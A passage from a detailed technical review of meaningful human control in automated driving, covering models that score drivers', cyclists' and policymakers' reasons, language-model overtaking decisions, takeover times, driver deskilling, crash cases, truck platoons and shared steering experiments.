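Tracking has a related weakness, because the model receives no input from a person during the drive. Calvert and Mecacci set the desired speed and the importance of time before the simulation starts, so the car behaves the same way whether its passenger is late for a train or afraid of passing too close to the cyclist. If the passenger changed their mind, the car would carry on as before, so it fails the test of whether its behaviour would change if the reasons for it did.

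The theory allows designers to supply the reasons by choosing formulas on behalf of drivers and cyclists. In that case, the simulation tests only whether the car follows its formulas. Finding out whether the formulas represent anybody's reasons would take evidence from drivers and cyclists, and the model uses none. Calvert and Mecacci also deliberately left out laws, norms and social values as too complex, so the most distal reason in the model is one driver's wish for a short trip.

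### What the numbers can be used for

Calvert and Mecacci anticipate some of this criticism. They argue that meaningful human control comes in degrees and has no theoretical maximum, because people's reasons conflict and no system can satisfy all of them. A score of 2.17 therefore means little by itself, and they warn against reading too much into absolute values. They think the scores make most sense in comparisons, for example between a car now and the same car earlier. They also invite other researchers to replace their formulas with better-founded ones.

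Later assessments differ. Santoni de Sio and colleagues, who include Calvert and Mecacci, concluded that the case showed that engineers can use meaningful human control quantitatively to design and optimise a system. Suryana, whose dissertation Calvert supervised, calls the formal representation of reasons hypothetical and notes that it relies on strong structural assumptions. He adds that the proposal remained conceptual and was never built into the control systems that researchers commonly use for automated vehicles. His description fits the evidence better, because the simulation shows that someone can write a controller with terms named after human reasons, but not that its score measures human control.

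Using the scores to compare cars is reasonable but has limits. If one car is at least as good as another on safety, duration, knowledge and capacity, it will never rank lower, whether the scores are added or multiplied. If it is better on some and worse on others, which is when a designer would most want to use the scores to choose, the ranking can depend on the formula. For example, a car with scores of 1.7 and 0 ranks above one with 0.8 and 0.8 when the scores are added, but below it when they are multiplied.

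## Controllers that weigh human reasons while driving

The designers of the 2020 overtaking model chose their formulas without consulting any drivers or cyclists. Suryana's dissertation, completed at Delft in June 2026, begins with experts' views on which reasons an automated car should consider. In later chapters, Suryana turns a few of those reasons into quantities that a car can calculate while driving. One method uses these quantities to decide when a plan needs to change, and another to choose between new plans. In a separate study, Suryana and others put the reasons into words, gave them to an AI model and recorded its decisions.

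### What experts would do behind a cyclist

Suryana approached 35 experts on automated vehicles and interviewed 18 of them, 12 from academia and six from industry. Seven worked in the Netherlands, six in the United States, four in Britain and one in Israel. Their fields ranged from motion planning and safety testing to ethics, psychology and law. Suryana first asked them what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre, and they gave reasons for their answers.

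Their answers fell into 13 categories of reasons, and the last four interviews added no new ones. The table shows the levels of driving behaviour at which each category came up.

| Level | Categories | Example from an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Normative | Rule compliance, social appropriateness, environmental impact, fairness, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction with others | Treat pedestrians and occupants equally, whatever their wealth |
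| Strategic | Environmental impact, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction, comfort | Take account of a passenger's wish to arrive sooner |
| Tactical | Rule compliance, social appropriateness, fairness, efficiency, acceptance, cultural adaptation, safety, interaction, comfort | Leave extra room when something blocks the view |
| Operational | Rule compliance, safety, continuous control, control transition, vigilance and readiness | Warn the driver in good time before handing back control |

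Only safety appears at all four levels. The level of a reason can also depend on the task. For example, efficiency is strategic when it means choosing a quick route, and tactical when it means not hesitating so long that the traffic behind has to stop.

This made the reasons hard to sort. The researchers first coded them independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They reached 0.77 for normative reasons and 0.62 for tactical ones, but only 0.11 to 0.22 for strategic reasons and 0 to 0.18 for operational ones. They settled the differences by discussion. The list of categories is therefore more reliable than its division into levels, which is a problem because the theory relies on those levels.

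The experts then watched a video in which an automated car taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half the car's speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double solid yellow lines forbid crossing into it.

Many experts predicted what would happen but didn't say what the car should do. Some thought the car would stay behind the cyclist because its makers had programmed it to obey the rules. Others expected the human driver to lose patience, take over and overtake. Among those who said what the car should do, the dissertation cites six who favoured overtaking and one, a specialist in law, who favoured staying behind. The six argued that a long wait could frustrate the drivers behind, make the cyclist nervous and increase emissions. They accepted breaking the rule only if the manoeuvre was safe.

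Finally, the experts ranked the intentions of a passenger who wants to be on time, a cyclist who wants a safe distance from the car, and a road policymaker who wants everyone to stay in their lane. One expert refused, saying that legal and safety obligations should decide the matter. Of the other 17, twelve put the cyclist first and five the policymaker. Ten of the 17 put the passenger last.

Suryana derives from these answers the principle that the safety of the most vulnerable comes first. Under this principle, a car obeys the law by default but may depart from it if safety is assured and doing so serves the public, not just the people in the car.

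The ranking gives this principle only partial support. A cyclist who wants a safe distance might be equally happy if the car dropped back 20 metres, so putting the cyclist first does not show that the car should overtake. The experts were also speaking for cyclists and passengers, who were not asked what they wanted.

### A supervisor that calls for a new plan

Suryana and colleagues simulated a similar situation, with a car behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road. The car already has a planner and a controller. The planner searches for the path with the lowest total cost:

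path cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × lack of smoothness + w₃ × closeness to obstacles + w₄ × breach of traffic rules

The controller then calculates the steering and acceleration needed to follow that path, and repeats the calculation at every time step. Normally w₄ is so large that the planner treats the forbidden lane much like an obstacle.

The supervision framework adds a third part, which works as follows:

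1. It measures the car's position, its distance from the cyclist and the time it has spent close behind.
2. It converts these measurements into a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people: the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist.
3. If any score falls below 0.7, it asks the planner for a new path.
4. The planner temporarily lowers w₄, so that paths across the line become affordable.
5. The controller follows the new path.

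The scores use these formulas:

policymaker = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

driver = e^(−0.2 × (seconds close behind − 10))

cyclist = e^(−0.2 × (8 − metres from the car)) × e^(−0.2 × (seconds close behind − 5))

Each exponential counts as 1 until the car passes the relevant threshold. "Close behind" means within 12 metres for the driver's score and within 8 metres for the cyclist's. The published formula for the cyclist's distance has the wrong sign, and would give a car 5 metres away a score of 1.8 when the maximum is 1. The formula here uses the sign from the group's later paper on scoring paths.

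| Reason | Full score | Below 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker: obey the lane rule | In its own lane | More than 1.8 m over the line |
| Driver: save time | Up to 10 s within 12 m of the cyclist | After 11.8 s |
| Cyclist: safety | More than 8 m away | Closer than 6.2 m |
| Cyclist: comfort | Up to 5 s within 8 m | After 6.8 s |

Without the supervisor, the simulated car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing down and speeding up, and reached its goal in 35 seconds. The driver's score fell almost to zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan after 11.5 seconds. The car crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist, moved back and arrived after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores dropped during the manoeuvre and then returned to 1.

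The framework closes the tactical control loop. The original controller corrected the car's speed and position, but nothing checked whether staying behind the cyclist was still a sensible plan. The supervisor compares the plan's effects with a reference, the minimum score of 0.7, and triggers a change of plan when they fall short. The new path then becomes the reference for the faster loop that steers and accelerates.

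Any of the three scores can trigger the supervisor, but Suryana and colleagues describe only one correction, which is to reduce the penalty for rule-breaking by lowering the weight w₄. That helps a car stuck behind a cyclist. If the car had instead strayed 2 metres over the line, the policymaker's score would fall, and lowering w₄ would make the car more likely to stay there. The researchers acknowledge that the trigger does not resolve conflicts between people's reasons, and leave the choice among alternative paths to later work.

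They also write the minimum scores into the planning problem as conditions that the car must always meet, but it cannot meet them all here. A car that passes 1.5 metres from the cyclist gets a safety score of e^(−0.2 × 6.5) = 0.27, below the minimum of 0.7. If it stays close behind, the driver's score falls below 0.7 instead. Taken literally, the rule would also require another new plan in the middle of overtaking. In practice, 0.7 is an alarm level rather than a guaranteed minimum.

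The simulation does not follow the experts' principle either. That principle rules out breaking the law just for the convenience of people in the car, but the driver's impatience set off the manoeuvre. The cyclist may also have benefited, but the supervisor would have done the same if the driver alone had benefited. Suryana notes that nobody has yet built the experts' order of priorities into such a system.

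### Choosing between paths

*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) addresses the missing step of choosing a new path. In its example, a cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road 7 metres wide with a 30 km/h limit and no oncoming traffic. The car's four candidate paths are to overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or to stay behind.

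The method applies formulas like the supervisor's at every moment along a path and averages the results, which gives one score per reason. If a person has several reasons, a first set of weights combines them. In the example each person has only one. A second set of weights, adding up to 1, then combines the people:

path score = balance × (w_P × policymaker + w_D × driver + w_C × cyclist)

With equal weights, the small gap ranked first and staying behind the cyclist ranked last. The small gap also ranked first when the driver had most of the weight. The large gap ranked first when the weights favoured the cyclist, and staying behind ranked first when they favoured the policymaker.

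Invented scores for three of the paths show how this happens. Suppose the policymaker, driver and cyclist give the small gap 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, the large gap 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, and staying behind 1, 0.2 and 0.4. Before the balance factor, the totals are:

| Weights for policymaker, driver, cyclist | Small gap | Large gap | Stay behind | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.53 | Small gap |
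| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.40 | Small gap |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.48 | Large gap |
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.93 | Stay behind |

If the policymaker and driver always have equal weights, the chosen gap switches from small to large when the cyclist's weight passes 0.4. Cars with weights of 0.39 and 0.41 would treat the cyclist quite differently. Suryana and colleagues found similar sudden switches in their simulation.

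The balance factor is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. It equals 1 when all the weights are equal and 0 when somebody has no weight at all:

balance = (1 − spread ÷ 0.577) × (smallest weight ÷ ⅓)

The spread is the root-mean-square difference between the weights and ⅓. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 0.189, so the balance is (1 − 0.189 ÷ 0.577) × 0.6 = 0.40. The paper gives 0.487 for this case, which is the result without dividing by 0.577.

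Either way, the factor cannot change the car's decision, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same number. With the weights above, the small gap drops from 0.84 to 0.34 and the large gap from 0.79 to 0.32, so the small gap still scores higher. If anyone's weight is zero, every path scores zero and the car has no basis for choosing. The factor could influence a designer who was comparing sets of weights, but it would always favour equal weights and would mark down the experts' weights for putting the cyclist first.

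Suryana and colleagues name equal weighting as a key limitation but do not say which weights would be right. They suggest that a regulator could use the method to infer the priorities behind a chosen path without seeing the carmaker's source code. This would give a range of weights, since many combinations lead to the same path.

The formulas also contain priorities. Suppose one path passes 1 metre from the cyclist and 1 metre over the line, and another passes 2 metres from the cyclist and 2 metres over the line. With the supervisor's 8-metre threshold, the extra metre raises the cyclist's safety score at that moment from 0.25 to 0.30 and lowers the policymaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67. The cyclist would need about 2.7 times the policymaker's weight to make the extra room worthwhile. This may partly explain why the small gap did so well with equal weights, and it conflicts with the experts'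 view that the cyclist's safety comes first.

A more serious problem appears with a fifth path, in which the car stays in its lane, 13 metres behind the cyclist. The policymaker's score is 1 because the car breaks no rule, and the cyclist's score is 1 because the car is more than 8 metres away. The driver's score, which is meant to reward saving time, is also 1 because its formula counts only time spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. This path therefore scores higher than every way of overtaking, whatever the weights, and would never trigger the supervisor. But at 5 km/h, the car would take 12 minutes to travel a kilometre instead of 2, and the passenger would miss the meeting.

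A simple fix for this loophole would be for the car to measure the time it has lost. The 2020 model did something similar by scoring speed and waiting time directly. But the loophole shows why a high score is weak evidence that the car is tracking human reasons. Close following is a reasonable sign of a driver's frustration only until the planner can raise the score in a way the designers didn't expect.

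### Giving the reasons to an AI model in words

*CARE Drive*, published in February 2026, replaces the formulas with written instructions. It tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. Each model received a simulated view from the car and a list of facts, such as speeds and distances, and had to decide whether to overtake a cyclist across a double solid line. Some instructions also included the 13 categories of reasons from the interviews and a rule that avoiding physical harm always came first.

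The researchers used three sizes of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, and left out newer ones because of cost and access. They also varied whether the model answered directly, reasoned step by step, or explored the two options as separate branches. The table shows how many times in 30 runs the model decided to overtake after 24 seconds behind the cyclist, with no other traffic.

| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
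|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

Without the reasons, the models never overtook, even when prompted to think step by step or in branches. The study's abstract describes a test of whether reasons "causally" influence decisions, while its discussion disclaims any causal claim. The experiment does show that the added text changed the decisions, since the researchers kept the scene the same. It does not show whether the models weighed the reasons or simply took a long list of considerations as permission to bend a rule, because the researchers always supplied all 13 categories together and did not try an unrelated text of similar length.

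To choose the best set of instructions, the researchers counted a decision to overtake as agreement with the experts. With an oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away and no limit on the length of the explanation, GPT-4.1 overtook in 93 per cent of runs when it used branches and in 30 per cent when it reasoned step by step. The researchers preferred branches partly for this reason. But the experts had seen a road with an empty opposite lane, so their answers do not show that the higher rate is better. The model also overtook less often, in 77 per cent of runs, when the road was empty.

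With the instructions fixed, the researchers varied the scene with the oncoming vehicle. They tested 120 combinations, 30 times each, and fitted a statistical model:

log-odds of overtaking = −1.95 + 3.02 × time to collision + 1.33 × vehicle behind − 0.87 × passenger in a hurry − 0.05 × time behind cyclist − 4.18 × short explanation

The two times are scaled from 0 for the shortest value tested to 1 for the longest. The other variables are 0 for no and 1 for yes. In the table, only one variable changes at a time.

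| Situation | Predicted chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle 1.7 s away, nobody behind, no hurry, 12 s behind the cyclist, explanation of any length | 12% |
| Oncoming vehicle 8.5 s away | 74% |
| Another vehicle behind the car | 35% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 6% |
| 24 s behind the cyclist | 12% |
| Explanation limited to a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model tracks one reason, since it overtook more often when it had more time to do so safely. It does not track the passenger's reason, because it was less likely to overtake when given the information that the passenger was in a hurry. Caution might justify ignoring the hurry, but it is hard to see why the hurry should be a reason not to overtake. A longer wait behind the cyclist did not significantly change how often the model overtook.

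The length of the explanation had the largest effect, although it is not a reason for anyone to overtake. With the oncoming vehicle 8.5 seconds away, asking for a few sentences cuts the predicted chance of overtaking from 74 to 4 per cent. The car's behaviour therefore depends heavily on the format of an answer, which has nothing to do with the people around the car.

Answer length also affects the delay in the control loop. Unlimited answers took 17 to 20 seconds on average, so the oncoming vehicle would probably have passed before the model produced a decision. Short answers took 4 to 6 seconds. When the researchers connected the model to a simulated moving car, they used short answers and had the car follow the cyclist while waiting for a response. The car overtook on the empty road and stayed behind the cyclist when there was oncoming traffic. This behaviour is sensible, but it came from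 the short-answer setting, in which the other reasons had almost no effect. Newer models may be faster and more consistent, which the same tests could check.

### One network for several levels

In these experiments, the language model made only a tactical choice, and other software still controlled the car. Some newer systems use a single neural network to turn camera images into driving actions. Michon's levels still describe the tasks that such a network performs, but they no longer correspond to identifiable parts of the system. The network may not produce a separate target speed or planned manoeuvre that an engineer could inspect.

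This removes some of the evidence that a nested design provides. When a conventional car passes roadworks too fast, an engineer can check whether the planner set the wrong speed or the controller failed to reach it. With a single network, the engineer sees only the final behaviour and has to change the scene or the instructions to find out what the car responds to. *CARE Drive* offers a method for running such tests. The network's own explanations cannot replace them, because it can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

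A supervisor that measures distances and waiting times can watch any car from outside, so the study is only partly right that the earlier methods need the intermediate decisions these networks hide. Suryana and colleagues say that their scoring also works with networks that learn the whole driving task, but it can choose a better path only if the network offers more than one. The outer loop can therefore remain as a separate monitor even when the inner levels merge, provided that the network accepts its corrections.

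The weights are harder to find in a language model, however. In the scoring method, they are numbers that a critic can read and dispute. A language model's weight for the passenger's hurry is unstated and results from both its training and the wording of its instructions. The researchers had to run the model thousands of times to discover that this weight was negative.

### Estimates of what people want

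The driver, the cyclist and the policymaker cannot directly influence any of these methods during a trip. For example, the driver's patience is fixed at 10 seconds, a value that Suryana and colleagues took from research on road users. A passenger who would happily wait a minute cannot change it. It would be easy to let the passenger set the limit. If the passenger set it to 60 seconds, the driver's score would trigger a new plan after 61.8 seconds instead of 11.8, and the car would respond to this passenger's reason instead of a typical one.

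Designers have to estimate a cyclist's reasons because the car cannot get them from the cyclist directly. Thresholds based on field tests with cyclists are better than guesses, though they treat a nervous child and a racing cyclist alike. The car will continue to track cyclists' reasons only if somebody compares the estimates with what cyclists report and changes the controller's constants when the estimates are wrong.

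The policymaker's reason does not need to be estimated, because the road markings show it. A double solid line forbids crossing by any distance, yet a car 1 metre over it still scores 0.82. Suryana and colleagues concede that the police may see compliance as all or nothing. Perhaps the road authority would accept a brief, careful crossing, as several experts did. But designers who build that assumption into a formula are relaxing the law on the authority's behalf. Mecacci and colleagues objected to the same thing in cars that imitate human speeding.

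The authority could itself write the exception. One of the experts pointed out that British law already allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) in this situation. The cyclists in the scoring example and in *CARE Drive* rode at 5 and 13 km/h, so under that rule the car could have overtaken both without weighing the law against anything.

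## The human driver as part of the loop

Most automated cars on sale work at SAE level 2 and rely on the driver to step in when the software fails, unlike the car that overtakes a cyclist in Suryana's simulations, which does not need a driver. A control-loop model of a level 2 car would have to include the driver as a component with a variable delay, limited attention and skills that fade without practice.

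### Out of the loop, level by level

Drivers are in a loop when they notice how the car's behaviour differs from what they want and can correct it. Human-factors researchers call a driver who no longer does this "out of the loop". A driver can be out of the loop at one of Michon's levels but not at the others. The table gives an example for each level, for a car travelling at 100 km/h.

| Level | A driver who is out of the loop | Example | Time left to act |
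|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | Is not steering or braking, and would not notice the car drifting | The car drifts sideways at 0.5 m/s, with 0.85 m to spare | 1.7 seconds |
| Tactical | Is not following the traffic around the car | A lorry 100 m ahead is doing 80 km/h | 18 seconds |
| Strategic | Does not know where the car is on its route | The right exit is 6 km ahead | 3 minutes 36 seconds |

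A driver who looks up from a phone every 30 seconds has about seven chances to choose the exit, but could easily miss the lorry and would almost certainly miss the drift. A driver can therefore keep strategic control while losing operational control. The strategic loop tolerates a delay of minutes, provided the car accepts a new destination from the driver.

At level 2, the driver and the software divide the operational loop. The software corrects the steering and speed, and the driver checks the result. People are poorly suited to monitoring. Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020), in *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, cite a series of studies in which drivers who only had to monitor became less aware of their situation and reacted more slowly. However, Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior*, describe earlier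 findings on the human factors of partly automated driving as mixed.

At level 3, the software takes over both checking and correcting, and the driver may have to take them back within seconds. At level 4, the people in the car can stay out of the operational and tactical loops for as long as the system is driving.

### Takeover times

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) reported in *Takeover time in highly automated vehicles* that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. At 100 km/h, a car covers about 56 metres in 2 seconds and 720 metres in 26.

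The time drivers take to resume control depends heavily on the circumstances. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compared average times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when a sound or vibration alerted them, and when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment. They took longer when they were holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect.

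Conditions with longer average times also produced a wider spread of times. A warning that allows only for the average time will come too late for many drivers. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that averages hide the slowest drivers, who are the ones likely to crash. The participants knew they were in an experiment, so they may have been readier than drivers on an ordinary commute.

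In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, a more recent analysis of 51 studies at levels 2 and 3, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found that an alert shortened takeover times by 64.7 per cent. At that rate, a driver who would need 6 seconds without an alert would need 2.1 seconds with one, and a car moving at 100 km/h would travel 59 metres before the takeover instead of 167. A head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, shortened takeover times by 14.8 per cent.

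Shorter takeovers were also rougher, with higher peak acceleration and less steady lane keeping. Urgency may explain both the speed and the roughness, since people in a hurry act quickly and steer hard. But takeover time measures only how long the driver takes to start acting, and the car may take longer to come back under control. The car can also alert the driver only if it detects its own failure. If it doesn't, the delay includes the time the driver takes to notice the failure.

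### Skills that drivers stop using

Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, tried to count the demands each level of automation places on a driver, using Jens Rasmussen's three types of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as changing gear, is automatic. Rule-based behaviour, such as giving way, follows a remembered procedure. Knowledge-based behaviour means working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation.

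The researchers started with a newly licensed European driver. They took 128 skills from a European working group on driving tests, 254 rules from the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, and 65 knowledge-based behaviours mainly from advanced driving courses. They then estimated how many of these a driver would still need at each level of automation. The estimates are ranges because systems and their operating conditions vary.

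| SAE level | Skills | Rules | Knowledge-based behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128 | 254 | 65 |
| 1 | 114–127 | 250–255 | 65–81 |
| 2 | 114 | 250 | 81 |
| 3 | 43–114 | 66–250 | 34–81 |
| 4 | 0–40 | 29–51 | 0 or unknown |
| 5 | 0–39 | 0–29 | Possibly 0 |

Partial automation removes some skills but adds 16 knowledge-based behaviours, because the driver has to supervise the system and understand which tasks each of them is doing. Heikoop and colleagues also note that the first tasks to be automated, such as adjusting the speed, are ones that people already do well. The harder tasks stay with the driver until higher levels of automation.

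The mismatch between the skills drivers regularly use and those they may suddenly need is largest at Level 3. In the most capable version, the driver uses only 43 skills, many of them preparations such as checking the tyres. When the car hands back control, the driver suddenly needs all 128, including 85 that may have gone unused for months. Without practice, skills and rules can decline until the driver has to think them through like an unfamiliar problem. The driver's delay in the control loop therefore grows as the automation improves, even if the driver is paying attention.

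The numbers are less exact than they look. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that they counted behaviours without weighing their importance, so checking the oil counts for as much as emergency braking. The figures for the higher levels are guesses about cars that were not yet available to consumers. Heikoop and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody had tested the framework empirically.

They conclude that level 3 fails the tracking condition because the system requires more of drivers than they can intend or perform. This seems to be a problem with tracing instead, since it concerns the driver's capacity. Their conclusion about tracing is more convincing. They argue that as drivers know less about the system and can do less, responsibility should move to people better placed to bear it, such as designers or control-room operators.

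### Responsibility without the ability to act

Calvert and colleagues looked for this mismatch in three crashes: the 2016 Tesla crash, a March 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and a May 2018 crash in which a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. In each, the software controlled the steering and speed, and the manufacturer or operator had made the driver responsible for watching the road.

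Looking only at operational control reveals no gap, because the software had that control. A gap appears when the same cars are judged by the conditions of meaningful human control. They failed the tracking condition because none of them braked suitably, although people had good reason to want them to. Whether they met the tracing condition is doubtful, because the drivers may not have understood the system's limits or their own, although they probably could understand that others might blame them. Calvert and colleagues describe the result as a discrepancy between the responsibility that people assign to drivers and the drivers' ability to fulfil it.

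In the Uber crash, the design gave the operator little help with monitoring. The system detected the pedestrian 6 seconds before the collision and determined that the car needed to brake 1.3 seconds before impact. But Uber had disabled emergency braking during computer control, and the system was not designed to alert the operator, who was distracted and reacted less than a second before impact. An alert at 1.3 seconds would probably have been too late for most people, but one at 6 seconds might have given an attentive operator enough time.

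This does not excuse every driver. People are generally poor at monitoring, but a particular driver may still have been able to do better, and the Uber operator might have seen the pedestrian by watching the road. The three crashes show that naming a driver as responsible does not put that driver in control, but they cannot show how often this gap occurs when nothing goes wrong.

### One loop shared by several drivers

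Truck platoons extend the problem to several cabs. The trucks drive close together to save fuel, and the followers automatically copy the leader's speed, which they receive by radio. *Full platoon control in Truck Platooning* (Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues, 2018) considers a platoon whose trucks follow each other 0.3 seconds apart, a gap of 6.7 metres at 80 km/h.

If two trucks travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the gap between them only has to cover the distance the second one travels before it starts braking. With a gap of 0.3 seconds, the second driver, who can see little except the truck in front, has to start braking within 0.3 seconds, which no driver can do reliably. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed up to 20 seconds to regain a high level of awareness. A truck at 80 km/h covers 444 metres in that time.

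Another thought experiment involves a platoon bound for Rotterdam. John, the lead driver, dislikes the signposted exit and drives past it without telling anyone. Some of the following drivers notice, take the wheel and leave at the correct exit. The others end up stranded in a provincial town with John, and their boss fires them on the grounds that each of them had a steering wheel.

The boss considers only operational control. Every following truck would have responded to its driver's manual input, but none responded to its driver's plan to reach Rotterdam. Calvert and colleagues conclude that only John had meaningful control, and that even the drivers who got away were partly lucky.

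Calvert and colleagues propose that a truck should follow the leader only while the lead driver's reasons are compatible with those of its own driver. If their destination had been entered, the trucks bound for Rotterdam would have left the motorway by themselves. This would work for exits, which the software can identify minutes ahead, but not for an emergency stop, when the following drivers have no time to express their reasons. For that case, Calvert and colleagues argue that the following drivers should not be responsible for how their trucks move. They would give the lead driver information about the state of every truck and driver in the platoon, leaving the lead driver with more to monitor.

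### What Tesla drivers reported

The mismatch between duty and ability also appears in interviews with people who use partial automation every day. Researchers at Delft interviewed 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, an early-access system that could also drive in towns. Both were level 2 systems, despite the name "Full Self-Driving". Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed 99 of the interviews in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*. They searched the transcripts for words such as "brake" close to words such as "safe" or "trust", and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

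| What the driver felt | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

The absence of unsafe cases in the first column is less impressive than it looks, because the feeling and the evidence about the car usually came from the same remark. For example, someone who complains that sudden braking was frightening also reveals that they did not want it.

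The 13 cases in which drivers felt safe anyway are more informative. One driver kept a foot by the accelerator to override any sudden braking, and another braked when the car approached a stop sign too fast. Suryana and colleagues counted these as failures of tracking. But if the conditions apply to the car and driver together, as Calvert and Mecacci proposed, the driver was closing the loop and the whole system still responded, though only while the driver paid attention.

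In his dissertation, Suryana used the same interviews to examine whether four safety features had worked as Tesla described and whether drivers felt safe with them. Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both criteria in more than 80 per cent of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. Drivers described cars that braked for no reason, missed debris on the road or issued a string of false warnings when the display restarted.

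Sometimes a feature worked as designed but still went against the driver's wishes. Lane keeping held the car in its lane but passed uncomfortably close to parked cars, and a collision warning reacted to a turning car that would be gone long before the Tesla arrived. No driver, however, was happy with a feature that had malfunctioned. A manufacturer that checks its cars only against its own specification will therefore miss some cases where the cars fail to track drivers' reasons.

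To assess tracing, Suryana looked at whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to intervene and accepted responsibility. The evidence was clearest on responsibility. Nineteen drivers agreed that they had to stay in control and were responsible, and one expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. Their habits were less consistent. Thirty-nine reported driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one. Some rested just enough weight on the wheel to satisfy its sensor, or jiggled it when a reminder appeared. Others admitted to reading roadside signs or looking at the scenery on the motorway.

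Many drivers trusted Full Self-Driving Beta less than Autopilot, so they were more careful with it. One described himself as "hyper aware" when using it. This creates a feedback effect in which a more reliable system gets a less attentive supervisor. One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a manufacturer that reassures its customers cannot also rely on them to be vigilant.

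Suryana concludes that the two Tesla systems did not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. The evidence supports this more strongly for tracking than for tracing. His criteria for drivers' knowledge came from Tesla's instructions, so they measured whether drivers knew and followed their duties, not whether they understood what the system can do. A driver could hold the wheel with both hands without knowing that sunlight can blind a camera. The sample was also unusual, because the researchers recruited through Tesla groups on social media and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly by their safety scores, so ordinary drivers might understand less.

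### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

If drivers lose attention when they have nothing to do, one remedy is to keep them steering. In May 2026, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* reported a simulator experiment that compared two ways of combining a driver with steering software. In *haptic shared control*, both turn the wheel at once and the driver feels the software's force:

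turning force = driver's force + software's force

In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time:

turning force = driver's force, if it exceeds 0.2 newton metres; otherwise the software's force

That threshold is roughly the pull of a small apple hung from the rim of the steering wheel. Once the driver had applied less force than this for more than a second, the software gradually took over again.

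The 24 participants were students and researchers at Delft, 13 men and 11 women aged 23 to 36. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove along 1.4 km of country road at a fixed 50 km/h, with no control over the pedals. They had to overtake slower traffic by moving into the opposite lane between oncoming vehicles. Each person drove once manually and then four times in each mode, in random order.

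In every automated run, the software followed a recorded path that cut across a motorcyclist, as if it had not detected the rider, and gave no warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might make mistakes and that they had to intervene if it behaved unsafely.

After each automated run, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, covering whether they had enough control, whether the car understood their intentions, whether they understood the car, whether they and the car were working together, and whether they felt responsible, safe and trusting. At the end they answered open questions about good and bad moments. The researchers also recorded the steering forces and the car's movements. They had predicted that shared control would do better on eight measures, and the data supported four of these predictions.

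| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 |
| Number of driver takeovers | More | 1.37 |
| Greatest steering force by the driver | Lower | 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | 0.35 |
| Opposing forces, steering reversals, jerkiness, distance from the recorded path | No clear difference | 0.10 or less |

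The two largest differences need some caution because the researchers measured them differently in the two modes. A reaction or takeover began under shared control when the driver's force opposed the software's, but under traded control only when the driver pushed hard enough to switch the software off. Holding the wheel firmly could therefore count as a quick reaction under shared control. The longer time to collision does not depend on this definition, so it is better evidence of a real safety benefit, though a smaller one.

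Participants also rated shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. Ratings of responsibility were high in both modes and did not differ significantly.

### What steering data can reveal

The experiment mainly tested whether researchers could infer a driver's sense of control from the car's own data. They confirmed one of the 15 links they had predicted between the measurements and the ratings. The more the driver and software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Another link was significant but in the opposite direction to the one predicted, with slower reactions associated with a stronger sense of control.

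Fifteen tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce, on average, about three false alarms in every four such experiments. A simple correction is to divide the threshold by 15, which gives 0.0033. The link with opposing forces, at p = 0.001, meets this stricter threshold. The odd result about reaction times, at p = 0.014, does not, and may be due to chance.

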